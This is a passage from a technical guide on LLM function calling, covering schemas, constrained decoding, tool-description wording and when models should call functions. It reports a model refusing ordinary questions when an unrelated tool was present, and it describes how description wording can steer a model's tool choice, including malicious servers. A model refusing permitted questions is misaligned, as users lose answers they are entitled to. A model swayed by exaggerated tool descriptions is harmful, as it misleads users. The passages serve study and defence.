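    "required": ["station_id", "substance", "year"],
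    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The value `nitrate_as_n` repeats the scale in a place the model can't skip, because it has to write those words to make the call. Anthropic similarly advises naming an argument `user_id` rather than `user`. It also suggests describing a function as one would to a new colleague, spelling out the specialised terms and query formats that the team takes for granted.

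Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, sort the useful contents of a description into five categories. For the river authority, these could be:

- when to use the function and when to use another, such as `get_station_peak`
- limits on an argument, such as the years the database covers
- arguments that depend on each other, such as a start date that needs an end date
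- arguments that must come from another function, such as the identifier of an alert the user wants to delete
- what the result contains and leaves out, such as the scale for nitrate

Each of the five categories appeared in fewer than 12% of the original descriptions of 4,585 public functions.

Under MCP, function names should be unique within a server but can repeat across servers, so an agent connected to two servers may find a function called `search` on each. In that case, the protocol recommends that the client add a prefix. Anthropic uses names like `asana_search` and `jira_search`, and has found that whether the service's name comes first or last noticeably affects its test scores. The better position depends on the model.

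### What a schema can and cannot enforce

A schema can reject a value only if it would be wrong for every question, so it will accept a valid value that does not fit what the user asked.

| Mistake | Does the better schema block it? |
|---|---|
| The call has no year | Yes, the year is required |
| The year is "last" | Yes, it must be a whole number |
| The station is RV-09 | Yes, it is not on the list |
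| The year is 2031 | Yes, it is above the maximum |
| The year is 2024 instead of 2025 | No |
| The station is RV-07 instead of RV-08 | No |
| The model calls `get_station_peak` | No, that call is valid too |
| The model reports 6.8 mg/l of nitrogen as nitrate | No, the call was correct |

Programmers can enforce a schema while the model writes the call or after it has finished.

Constrained decoding limits which tokens a model can choose as it writes. A model produces text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every token it knows at each step. Before the model starts, the software turns the schema into rules for which tokens may come next at each point. At every step, it sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and picks from the rest. After `"year": `, for example, the model can only write digits. This is how a strict mode can guarantee that the arguments fit the schema.

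The filter can also turn an obvious mistake into a hidden one. Suppose a user asks about ammonium, which the function doesn't cover, and the model assigns a probability of 0.70 to "ammonium", 0.20 to nitrate, 0.06 to nitrite and 0.04 to phosphate. Without the filter, the model would probably write "ammonium", the harness would reject the call, and the model could tell the user that the data are missing. With the filter, the three permitted values share all the probability, and nitrate rises to 0.67. The user would most likely get a valid figure for the wrong substance. The programmers could prevent this by adding a permitted value such as `not_covered`, for which the function returns a list of the substances it covers.

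Tests also show that a validly formatted call can still be wrong. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared ordinary and constrained output on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The Llama and Mistral models already wrote calls in a valid format every time, and constraining them changed their accuracy by 0.0 points. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), restricting a model to the names of the available functions eliminated invented names, but the model still picked wrong functions. A prompt that guided the choice raised accuracy substantially more than the restriction did.

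Constraints help most when a model often gets the format wrong. According to *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), they eliminate malformed calls, which makes small models much more accurate. The study cites earlier work in which instructing models to answer in JSON (the format of the definitions above) lowered accuracy by about 3.9 points, and enforcing the format lowered it by about 1.6 more. That work did not cover function calling, and its researchers warned against applying the result there.

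Some scores also overstate how well constraints work. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scores format and content separately, which is better than checking format alone. But half of its content score for function calls depends on choosing the right function and the other half on whether the required arguments are present, so a call with the wrong year, such as 2024 instead of 2025, would still get full marks.

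The alternative is validation with retry, as in the nuclear plant system, where software checks the finished call and makes the model try again if an argument is invalid. Each retry takes an extra turn, but the method works with any model and can enforce rules too complicated for a decoder. It can also check facts that are not in the schema, such as whether a station was closed that year. How well the model recovers depends partly on the wording of the error message.

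### The Schema First study

Sigdel and Baral (2026) isolated the effect of the schema itself in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*. They gave an agent functions for investigating software faults, such as searching logs, reading measurements and applying a patch, and presented them in three ways. The first described every argument and its limits in ordinary prose, the second did so in a schema, and the third used the same schema but also returned a detailed report on the faulty field when a call was invalid.

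In comparisons of schemas with prose descriptions, the schema often contains more information than the prose. Sigdel and Baral avoided this problem by generating both from one master definition of each function, so the prose listed the same required fields and permitted values as the schema.

The agent attempted eight tasks with limits of 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. With three presentations and three random seeds, this makes 288 runs, of which 12 timed out and did not count. The table gives the average number of errors per run.

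| Presentation | Calls that broke the format | Valid calls that failed when run | Valid calls that did not help | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 5.39 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Schema | 3.72 | 0.00 | 3.03 | 0 |
| Schema and detailed errors | 3.72 | 0.00 | 3.03 | 0 |

The schema reduced format errors by about 31%, but the agent solved no task in any condition. Format errors and failed runs together fell by 2.21 per run, while valid but unhelpful calls rose by 2.10. With the schema, calls that would otherwise have failed appear to have become valid but mostly unhelpful.

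The experiment used only one very small model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. The three seeds probably added little, because the model chose its tokens deterministically. No run succeeded, so the study cannot show whether schemas or detailed error messages help an agent finish a task. It does show that an agent can make fewer format errors without getting closer to a solution, and that a benchmark that counted only valid calls would have recorded an improvement.

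### MCP's schema rules since July 2026

MCP schemas are written in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing data. Earlier versions of the protocol allowed only part of it, and the workarounds caused bugs. In one case, according to Model Context Protocol, a schema that referred to another definition disabled every function on its server. The version of 28 July 2026 allows any keyword from the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).

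The new keywords can express rules that depend on the values of other arguments. The schema of `river`, the single function for all the authority's operations, would accept a request for a mean with no year. Two additional lines solve that problem:

```json
"if":   {"properties": {"action": {"const": "station_mean"}}, "required": ["action"]},
"then": {"required": ["station_id", "substance", "year"]}
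```

Vincent Caldeira works through a similar case in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Improving Tool-Call Reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*. A bank's `transfer_funds` function needs a compliance code for amounts over $10,000. The old version states this rule only in the description, which a model can ignore. The new version makes the code compulsory with an `if` and `then` pair, and the server rejects a call that lacks a required code before any money moves. A `oneOf` keyword also requires the details of either an internal transfer or a wire transfer, but not a mixture.

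Caldeira's demonstration also shows a limit of schemas. The schema includes the correct code so that the example can run, but a model could copy that code even if no one had approved the transfer. He points out that a real bank would have to check the approval on its own server and keep the code out of the schema.

MCP now permits `oneOf`, but the software that reads models' calls may still not support it reliably, the problem Liu and colleagues had. Until it does, programmers need to repeat `oneOf` rules in the description and check them in code.

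MCP requires servers to validate all inputs. Since the previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), a server should report an invalid argument in an ordinary result marked as an error, and clients should pass this result to the model so it can correct the call. For a function with no arguments, MCP recommends a schema that accepts only an empty object. In the welding experiment, a model invented arguments for such a function, and this schema would have blocked the call.

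Anyone can publish a server, including one with a malicious schema. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids software from automatically following a schema's references to network addresses. It also recommends limiting a schema's depth or the time spent checking it, so that a malicious schema can't tie up the validator.

None of these rules cover what a description must contain. MCP defines a description only as a human-readable account of what the function does, so "Gets station data." is valid.

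### How much better wording helps

Programmers taught early systems to use functions by putting several solved tasks in the prompt for the model to imitate. Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models* that written documentation could replace these examples. On a set of maths problems based on tables, GPT-3.5 did as well with documentation alone as with 16 examples.

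They also renamed 200 Google Cloud commands so that the model could not rely on what it had learned in training. A few examples could not cover so many commands. In one case, the model needed the option `--port`, which the examples did not show, and it wrote `-P` instead, an option from a familiar Linux command. It did much better with documentation. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the basic method of giving the model a definition without worked examples is now standard.

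Later researchers have studied how good the documentation needs to be. Guo and colleagues describe a function that finds the year of a scientific work. When asked about Newton's law of gravitation, an agent entered "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title. When the description specified that the function needs the full title, the agent entered *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, and the call worked.

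Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to improve function descriptions automatically. At first, most of its training examples included records of how agents had succeeded or failed with a function. The researchers gradually replaced these with examples that had only the function's definition, so that the model could learn to rewrite the description of a function that no agent had ever used. They trained it on 991 functions and tested it on others.

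The table gives the share of questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly with each set of descriptions. Questions with several steps counted as correct only if every step was right.

| Descriptions | Questions with several steps | Questions with one step |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.5% | 59.2% |
| Rewritten by a model following general guidelines | 41.5% | 61.6% |
| Rewritten by the trained model | 44.6% | 60.7% |

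General guidelines, such as stating when to use a function and what its arguments accept, accounted for 8.0 of the 11.1 points gained on the harder questions. On single-step questions, following them gave slightly better results than the trained model. The trained model's advantage grew when the researchers gave the agent up to 150 other functions to choose from.

In the main test, the researchers ran the correct call at each step, even when the agent had chosen a different one. The scores therefore measure how well the agent understood each function, not how an early mistake could spoil later steps in real use. The gains were also smaller with stronger models on the Berkeley leaderboard, at about 2.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro.

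A model that rewrites descriptions without testing the functions can make things up. Guo and colleagues warn that their model may invent limits that the server does not impose. If it wrote that `get_station_mean` covers only the years up to 2020, an agent would tell users there were no data for 2025.

Longer descriptions also have drawbacks. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, added every component they considered necessary to the descriptions of public MCP functions. The median success rate rose by 5.85 percentage points, but the agents took 67.46% more steps, and performance got worse in 16.67% of cases. A developer who adds a paragraph to every description should therefore expect more calls and test whether the results improve.

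### Wording that wins the model's choice

When several functions do the same job, the wording of their descriptions alone can determine which one the model calls. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, edited the descriptions of otherwise identical functions and found that adding a single sentence could make models use a function more than seven times as often.

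Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, found a similar effect with real servers. They collected ten groups of five MCP servers with equivalent functions, such as managing files, and rewrote the description of one server in each group. GPT-4o-mini then chose a server for each of 1,000 requests. It picked the one with the rewritten description 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The researchers do not report how often the model chose that server before the rewrite, so the gain from rewriting could be larger or smaller than 52 points.

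Another test varied one quality of the description at a time. The model chose a function 11.6 percentage points more often when its description clearly explained what it does and when to use it, 8.8 points more often when the description was accurate, 5.9 when it was complete and 1.5 when it was brief. The effect of accuracy is odd, because the model cannot see the code to check the description. It presumably responded to precise wording, and a precise but false description might have worked just as well.

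Developers who control the whole library can use these effects to steer the model towards the right function. With public servers, the same effects give providers an incentive to exaggerate what their functions do. MCP requires clients to distrust a server's annotations, which are optional labels describing a function's behaviour, unless they trust the server. Descriptions from unknown servers should be treated with the same caution.

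Many public descriptions are poor. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare descriptions with code across 10,831 MCP servers, and counted these problems among others:

| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| Function name also used elsewhere | 7,894 |
| Confusing account of what the function does | 3,572 |
| Wrong meaning given for an argument | 3,449 |
| No description of the result | 3,093 |
| No indication of when to use the function | 2,972 |
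| Side effects left out | 773 |

The most worrying defects are descriptions that misstate an argument's meaning or omit a side effect, because the model cannot detect them. Shared names matter less, since a client can add prefixes. Hasan and colleagues examined 856 functions on 103 servers and found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions, while 56% did not state the function's purpose clearly. The 97.1% is high partly because a description would count as defective if any one of six components was missing or weak, and the 56% is more informative. Both teams used language models to find the defects, and Wang and colleagues collected their servers in March 2025, so the exact counts are uncertain and may have changed.

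### Anthropic's revision loop

Since the effect of a sentence is hard to predict, Anthropic recommends testing descriptions in the same way as code. Its engineers describe a loop with five steps:

1. They write realistic tasks with answers that a program or another model can check. A weak task names the function's arguments, as in a request to search the payment logs for customer 9182. A strong one resembles a real complaint, in which customer 9182 was charged three times and the agent has to find the relevant log entries and any other customers affected.
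2. They run an agent on each task in a simple loop, and ask it to write down its reasoning and comments before each call. They record accuracy, running time, the number of calls, tokens and errors.
3. They read the transcripts, including the calls and results. Repeated errors about invalid arguments suggest an unclear description. The agent's own comments help, but the engineers warn that what it leaves out can matter more.
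4. They paste the transcripts into Claude Code, which finds patterns and revises many functions at once, keeping the descriptions consistent with the code.
5. They test the revised functions on held-out tasks, which played no part in the revision. Otherwise, a description could improve the score only because it suits the particular tasks used to write it.

Reading transcripts can reveal problems that a score would not show. When Anthropic launched its web search function, Claude kept adding "2025" to its queries unnecessarily, which skewed the results. The team fixed this by changing the function's description.

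This loop improved Anthropic's internal functions for Slack, a messaging service, and Asana, a project management service. On the held-out tasks, the versions that Claude had optimised scored higher than those written by people, and higher than "expert" versions written by either researchers or Claude. Some of the gain may come from changes other than wording.

The size of the river authority's held-out set matters. Suppose the agent answers 70% of 50 questions correctly with the old descriptions and 80% of another 50 with the new ones. The difference is five questions, or 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 500 questions in each set, the standard error would fall to 2.7 points. Running both versions on the same questions would make the comparison more precise.

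### How many rewrites are enough

Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, automated a narrower version of this loop at Microsoft. Their agent for group chats passes each request to one or more of nine skills, such as email, calendar or people search, which it chooses by their descriptions. A model drafts each description from the skill's name. The system then collects the requests that the agent wrongly sent to the skill or failed to send there, and the model revises the draft to correct these mistakes.

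The researchers replaced one description at a time and tested the agent on 372 requests written by the company's experts. Average selection F1 was 79.4% with the descriptions that people had tuned by hand, 78.4% with the first drafts, and 79.2% after either one revision or up to ten. Since repeated runs differed by about 0.8 points, the revised descriptions were as good as the manual ones. The main benefit was speed, as tuning one description took a scientist 120 minutes and the automated process 3.8 minutes.

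They also tested the method on ToolBench, a collection of about 16,000 public functions with terse descriptions written for programmers. When the agent had to choose from 20 search results, one revision raised F1 by 4.45 points. When it had a fixed set of 3 to 15 functions, it already scored about 91%, and revision added less than a point. Drafts written without examples of mistakes lowered the score in that setting by 0.8 to 1.4 points. A developer with a small library is therefore better off correcting specific mistakes than having a model rewrite everything.

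Most of the gain came from functions that the agent often confused at the start. Those with an initial F1 below 65% gained 6.27 points on new requests, about ten times as much as the rest.

Rewriting a description did not help when two skills covered some of the same requests. The new description worked on the examples used to write it but failed on new ones, so a large gap between its scores on the two sets is a sign that the functions need to change. Suppose the river authority had one function for means over the calendar year and another for means over the hydrological year, which starts in autumn. A user who asks for "the mean in 2025" might want either, and the model could not tell which from any description. A single function with a required argument for the type of year would at least make the model's choice visible in the call.

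## Deciding whether to call a function at all

Clear definitions help a model pick the right function, but first it has to decide whether the question needs one. That decision has four possible outcomes:

| Question | The model calls a function | The model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a function: "What was the mean nitrate at RV-08 in 2025?" | Needed call made: the user gets 6.8 mg/l from the database | Needed call skipped: the user gets a number the model made up |
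| Needs no function: "What does mg/l mean?" | Needless call made: the user waits longer, and the result may distract the model | Needless call avoided: the user gets a quick, correct answer |

Skipping a needed call is usually the worse mistake, because an invented figure looks just like a retrieved one.

Sometimes a question needs data that no function provides. Suppose a user asks for the median nitrate at RV-08 in 2025. The authority has functions for the mean and the peak but none for the median, so the model should tell the user that or ask whether the mean would do. If it calls `get_station_mean` and reports 6.8 as the median, the call's arguments are all valid and the user has no way to notice the mistake.

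### When memory is enough

A model can recall many facts from training in a single request, without waiting for a database. For a fact that appears in thousands of documents, such as the capital of France, answering from memory is faster and cheaper than calling a function, and the answer is almost always right.

The danger is that a model writes just as fluently about things it has rarely or never seen. Obscure facts appear only a few times in its training data, and events after its training or readings in a private database don't appear at all. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that contrasts common knowledge with invented events, which no model could have learned about. The benchmark also includes calculations and step-by-step procedures, because a model can understand a task and still fail when the numbers get too large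 or the steps too many. Most models can work out 235 × 48 unaided, but not a product in the trillions.

Models often misjudge the limits of their own knowledge. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) had models attempt each maths problem in a set 1,024 times without functions, then gave them functions to use as they liked. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it had solved unaided more than 90% of the time. Both Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call on problems they had solved less than 20% of the time.

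### How often models choose wrongly

Whether a question needs a function depends on the model, since a strong model can answer questions that a weak one can't. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore asked each model every question ten times without functions. They counted a call as needless if the model was right all ten times, and as needed otherwise. They then offered the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search function for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. The table is calculated from their counts.

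| Model | Arithmetic: called when needed | Arithmetic: called when not needed | Facts: called when needed | Facts: called when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator more often when it didn't need it than when it did. Across the models tested, the decision whether to call a function was wrong on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. The definition of need is strict. If a model answers correctly nine times out of ten without a function, answering directly still counts as skipping a needed call. The models were also small.

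A needed call does not always help, so Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured whether a call helps separately from whether it is needed. They asked seven models to describe 500 people, places and other subjects from real chat logs, first without web search, then with a required search, and then with the choice of whether to search. Another model graded the descriptions from 0 to 1. The last column shows the score each model would have received if it had searched only where searching improved its answer.

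| Model | No search | Always searches | Model decides (share searched) | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 |

For GPT-5.5, searching every time was hardly better than never searching, because gains on some subjects and losses on others nearly cancelled out. Searching also had mixed effects for GPT-OSS-120B, improving 44% of the descriptions that had been poor or middling without it and worsening 32% of those that had been good.

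The hindsight scores are too high to be a realistic target. They are based on the better of two finished answers, so they partly reflect luck, especially for GPT-5.5, whose answers vary between attempts.

### The ToxPipe evaluation

Combs, Saddler and colleagues (2026), in *ToxPipe*, tested whether functions help a strong model answer specialist questions. ToxPipe is a software platform for toxicologists, built at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences. The team compared three arrangements:

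- GPT-5.5 alone, answering from memory.
- GPT-5.5 with document retrieval, in which software searches reports from the US National Toxicology Program and gives the model the passages that match the question.
- GPT-5.5 as an agent, with functions it could call at will. These look up chemicals in a database of more than a million, analyse molecules, search the medical literature and search the same reports.

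The questions came in four sets. The first had 474 multiple-choice questions from toxicology board exams of 2000 to 2007. The second had ten questions that the team wrote to encourage the use of functions, giving chemicals as structural codes rather than names. The other two sets had 300 and 320 questions about the effects of 20 chemicals on humans and on rats, but only 57 and 12 had known answers to score against.

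For each question, the institute's experts listed the statements that a good answer should contain. GPT-5.5 answered each question three times in each of three rounds. Three models (GPT-5.5 itself, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash) then judged what share of the expected statements each answer contained, giving 27 judgements per question in each arrangement.

| Question set | Questions scored | Alone | With document retrieval | With optional functions |
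|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board exams | 474 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Written to encourage function use | 10 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Effects on humans | 57 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Effects on rats | 12 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Functions made little difference on the exam questions, which GPT-5.5 may have seen in training. The gain on the ten questions written for functions was about half a question.

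The drop on the rat questions is larger, but it equals only about two of the 12 questions. All three judges gave lower scores when the model had functions, and the score fell in all three rounds, so one unusual judge or one unlucky run cannot explain the drop. But every round used the same 12 questions, so we cannot tell whether other questions about rats would give the same result.

Poor data is one likely cause. The team had stored some reports several times, much of the text extracted from them was garbled, and the search relied on an old model. These faults affected document retrieval most directly, but the agent could search the same collection. The functions' data also didn't cover many of the rat questions. Combs and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea, that GPT-5.5 may have relied on function results over knowledge from its training, or that long results may have overwhelmed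 its context.

The scoring may also have favoured answers from memory. An answer gains marks for each expected statement and loses none for false ones, so a long list of possible effects can score higher than a cautious answer limited to what the database confirms. Some of the fall could therefore reflect shorter answers rather than worse ones.

The team also reran failed attempts until they finished and kept no record of the failures. The results therefore don't show how often a user would have received no answer, which matters more for an agent that depends on outside services. Rerunning can't explain why the agent scored lower, since it would tend to raise the agent's score.

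The model's choices may also have contributed. The team noticed informally that GPT-5.5 had difficulty deciding which functions to call and sometimes left out helpful ones. They reported scores by question set, but did not separate questions where it called a function from those where it did not. Comparing the agent's calls on each question with the answer GPT-5.5 gave on its own would show whether it lost marks by skipping useful calls or by relying on useless results.

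### When an unused function changes the answer

A function can also make a model's answers worse without being called. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models answered 98.2% correctly when they had no functions, and 63.5% when they had one related function that the question did not need, such as a lookup for current astronomical data.

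| Model | Correct, no function | Correct, needless function available | Called the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Llama often called the function and failed. Flash-Lite rarely called it, but refused questions as though it could discuss only the function's topic. Without functions, it correctly said that an anemometer measures wind, but with a weather function available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. A test that checked only for needless calls would have given Flash-Lite a score of over 90%.

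The researchers then added a short instruction explaining that the functions are optional and do not limit what the model may answer. The average across the six models rose to 88.0%, but the instruction also discouraged some useful calls. On questions that needed the function, GPT-OSS 20B's call rate fell from 94.4% to 72.4%, and its share of correct answers fell from 84.6% to 79.8%.

Nobody has tested whether this effect lowered GPT-5.5's scores in ToxPipe. Models differ so much that a developer has to test the chosen model with and without its functions, on questions it can answer unaided.

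### When no function fits

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard includes an irrelevance test, in which none of the available functions can answer the question and the model should not call any. Zeng and colleagues found that leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, passed 80.2% of these cases on average, while open models passed 62.5%.

The test is easier than many real situations because the functions often have nothing to do with the question. It also doesn't check what the model does instead of calling a function. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) addresses both problems. It pairs questions with closely related functions, such as a request for a student's grades when the only function retrieves student records. It also checks whether the model calls a function, asks for missing information, says that it cannot answer, or answers directly.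 Every question needs outside data, so a direct answer is always made up.

GPT-4o chose the right kind of response 61.3% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 64.3%. Many smaller models tended not to say when they could not answer. The Qwen models usually made up an answer or asked for more information instead. Llama 3.1 8B favoured a function call in 67% of cases where it had no functions to call. These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

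A model is more likely to call the wrong function when the details in a question fit that function's arguments. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions such as whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store. The only function available checks Nintendo Switch prices, but it takes a game title and a region, and the question provides both. Five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters made a wrong call in up to 41.9% of such cases, compared with less than 0.2% for random pairs of questions and functions. When the question and the function shared more details, the rate rose as high as 90.4%. Replacing one of the function's arguments with one that the question did not mention cut wrong calls by 58% for Qwen3-8B and 83% for another model.

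The median question has the same structure, because the user has given the station, substance and year that `get_station_mean` needs. Errors like this can cancel much of the benefit of predefined functions. In the earlier example with 70% coverage, forcing 41.9% of the uncovered questions into a function that didn't fit would raise wrong answers from 1.4% to 14.0%, almost as many as when the model wrote all the SQL itself.

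Developers can reduce these errors by stating in the description that the function does not return medians. They can also add a function called `cannot_answer`, which lets the model report that no function in the library fits the request, much as the `not_covered` value let it report that a substance was not covered. The function takes a short explanation of what is missing, which the harness can log so that programmers know which functions to write next.

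### Teaching the model when to call

Prompting is the simplest way to influence whether a model calls a function, but it gives only crude control. Sun and colleagues tried five instructions, ranging from "tool use is mandatory" to a ban on functions. Telling the model to call functions only if necessary changed almost nothing. Telling it that calls were expensive reduced both needless and needed calls. For each call saved per task, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 17.3 points on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones, though Llama-3.3-70B lost almost nothing.

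Asking models to reason first about whether to call a function sometimes lowered their accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B described the call it was about to make but never wrote a valid one, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

The model's hidden state, the set of numbers it computes while reading the question, worked better. A simple classifier trained on these numbers predicted whether the model would fail without a function. The harness then started the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question", and the model continued from there. This cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it is not available to developers who use a model through a company's API.

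Sun et al. and Cheng et al. both conclude that models often recognise the need for a function but fail to call it. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a classifier can succeed by detecting hard questions, whatever the model knows about its own abilities. For instance, large numbers make an arithmetic problem look hard. Cheng et al.'s classifiers were noticeably less successful on TruthfulQA, where the wording gives fewer clues to difficulty.

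Training can change whether a model calls a function more reliably, but it can also make the model too cautious. Ross and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned from examples of correct responses. In preference training, it saw each correct response next to a wrong one, including calls with missing or altered arguments.

| Training | Right kind of response on When2Call | No call when no function fits (Berkeley) | Correct call when one fits (Berkeley) |
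|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary function-calling data | 49.1% | 36.3% | 62.2% |
| Added examples of when not to call | 68.2% | 61.0% | 57.5% |
| Preference training | 70.0% | 78.1% | 62.5% |

The added examples made the model miss some calls it should have made. Preference training avoided this loss, but in a smaller model with 4 billion parameters it only partly reversed the loss.

In *Adapting While Learning* (2025), Lyu, Cao and colleagues first taught Llama 3.1 8B to solve scientific problems unaided, using solutions obtained with simulators and other functions. They then sorted the problems by how often the model succeeded, and trained it to answer the easy ones directly and call functions for the hard ones. Its accuracy in choosing whether to call a function rose from 51.2%, about the same as guessing, to 63.9%. The share of correct answers rose from 56.2% to 66.1% when the model could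 choose whether to call functions, and from 30.2% to 59.3% when it had none. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning the subject.

Training can also cause over-calling. Many developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Zeng and colleagues found that rewarding only correct final answers led a model to make more and more calls, since needless calls did not reduce its reward. When the reward also took efficiency into account, a 7-billion-parameter model made 66.7% fewer calls and a 32-billion-parameter model made 60.7% fewer, with no loss of accuracy.

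### Forcing the call

Developers can also require the model to call a function for every question, which helps models that skip needed calls. In the web search test by Wu and colleagues, Mistral never searched when it had the choice, and requiring searches raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83. In MCP-GRANITE, 28.2% of runs with the single broad function ended without a call. Requiring a call could have prevented this. Stronger models may need less help. At Ontario Power Generation, GPT-4o was good at deciding whether to call a function, but smaller models struggled.

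Forcing a call helps on some questions and hurts on others. Let *n* be the share of questions that need a function, *s* the share of those on which the model now skips the call, and *g* the average gain in accuracy from making it. Among the other questions, let *a* be the share on which the model now avoids a call, and *h* the average loss in accuracy from having to make one. Forcing calls raises overall accuracy if

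*n*·*s*·*g* > (1 − *n*)·*a*·*h*.

Suppose the model skips 10% of needed calls, and making them would raise accuracy on those questions by 0.9. Suppose it also avoids 80% of needless calls, and making those would lower accuracy on those questions by 0.3. Forcing a call on every question then helps only if more than about 73% of questions need one. A page that answers questions about the authority's measurements would probably exceed this threshold, but a general assistant for its staff would not.

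A forced call also prevents the model from asking for a missing year or saying that no function fits. A developer who requires a call should therefore include a `cannot_answer` function and one that asks the user a question.

### A compulsory inspection

Developers can also make only certain steps compulsory. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. The system writes constitutive models, mathematical descriptions of how a material responds to load. One agent, the Creator, writes a model in Python to fit measurements of brain tissue, rubber or pig skin. Another, the Inspector, reads the code and judges whether it obeys nine physical constraints. One constraint is that stretching the material and returning it to its original shape must not create energy.

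The harness sends every working model to the Inspector instead of letting the Creator decide when it needs an inspection. If the Inspector finds a violation, the harness returns the code to the Creator with an explanation. Inspection is mandatory because even Claude Opus 4.7, the stronger of the two language models tested, broke a constraint in about one in ten of its proposals.

They also wrote numerical tests that check each constraint on many sample deformations. In one version, the Inspector could call these tests as functions but was instructed to do so only when it was unsure. The researchers used the same tests to decide which finished models were valid.

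| Arrangement | Valid models, Claude Opus 4.7 | Valid models, Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Creator alone | 90% | 47% |
| Compulsory inspection | 95% | 60% |
| Compulsory inspection, optional numerical tests | 93% | 83% |

Each percentage covers about 120 models, so the differences for Opus could be due to chance, but Kimi's gain from the numerical tests is too large to be explained by chance. Opus usually called one or two of the tests, while Kimi called either all of them or none.

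Opus sometimes skipped a test because it was wrongly confident that a constraint held, which is the same mistake as answering from memory when a call is needed. But the tests made Opus more efficient, because extra rounds of training were rare when it had them. Without them, 97% of the models it rejected were valid, and these mistaken rejections added about one extra round per run.

The researchers kept the numerical tests optional to measure the Inspector's own judgement. A developer who only wants valid models has no reason to do this. If the harness ran all the tests on every model and rejected any that failed, every finished model would pass them. Passing on a sample of deformations would still not prove mathematically that a model is valid.

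The river authority can apply the same reasoning to a check that every answer needs. Before the harness shows an answer to the user, ordinary code could confirm that each concentration in it appears in a function's result from the same conversation. This would catch a figure the model had made up, even if the model had decided not to call a function. It would not catch a mean reported as a median, so the model would still have to recognise when no function fits the request.

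## Tasks that need several calls

A task often needs more than one function call. Comparing the eight river stations takes eight calls to `get_station_mean`, and an error in any of them can make the answer wrong.

### The arithmetic of chained calls

If a task needs *n* calls and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, all of them succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.98, all the calls in a comparison that needs eight station look-ups succeed with probability 0.98⁸, or about 0.85. The model would therefore make a mistake in about one such comparison in seven.

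| Success per call | 4 calls | 8 calls | 20 calls | 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 66% | 43% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 66% | 36% | 8% |
| 0.98 | 92% | 85% | 67% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 99.6% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

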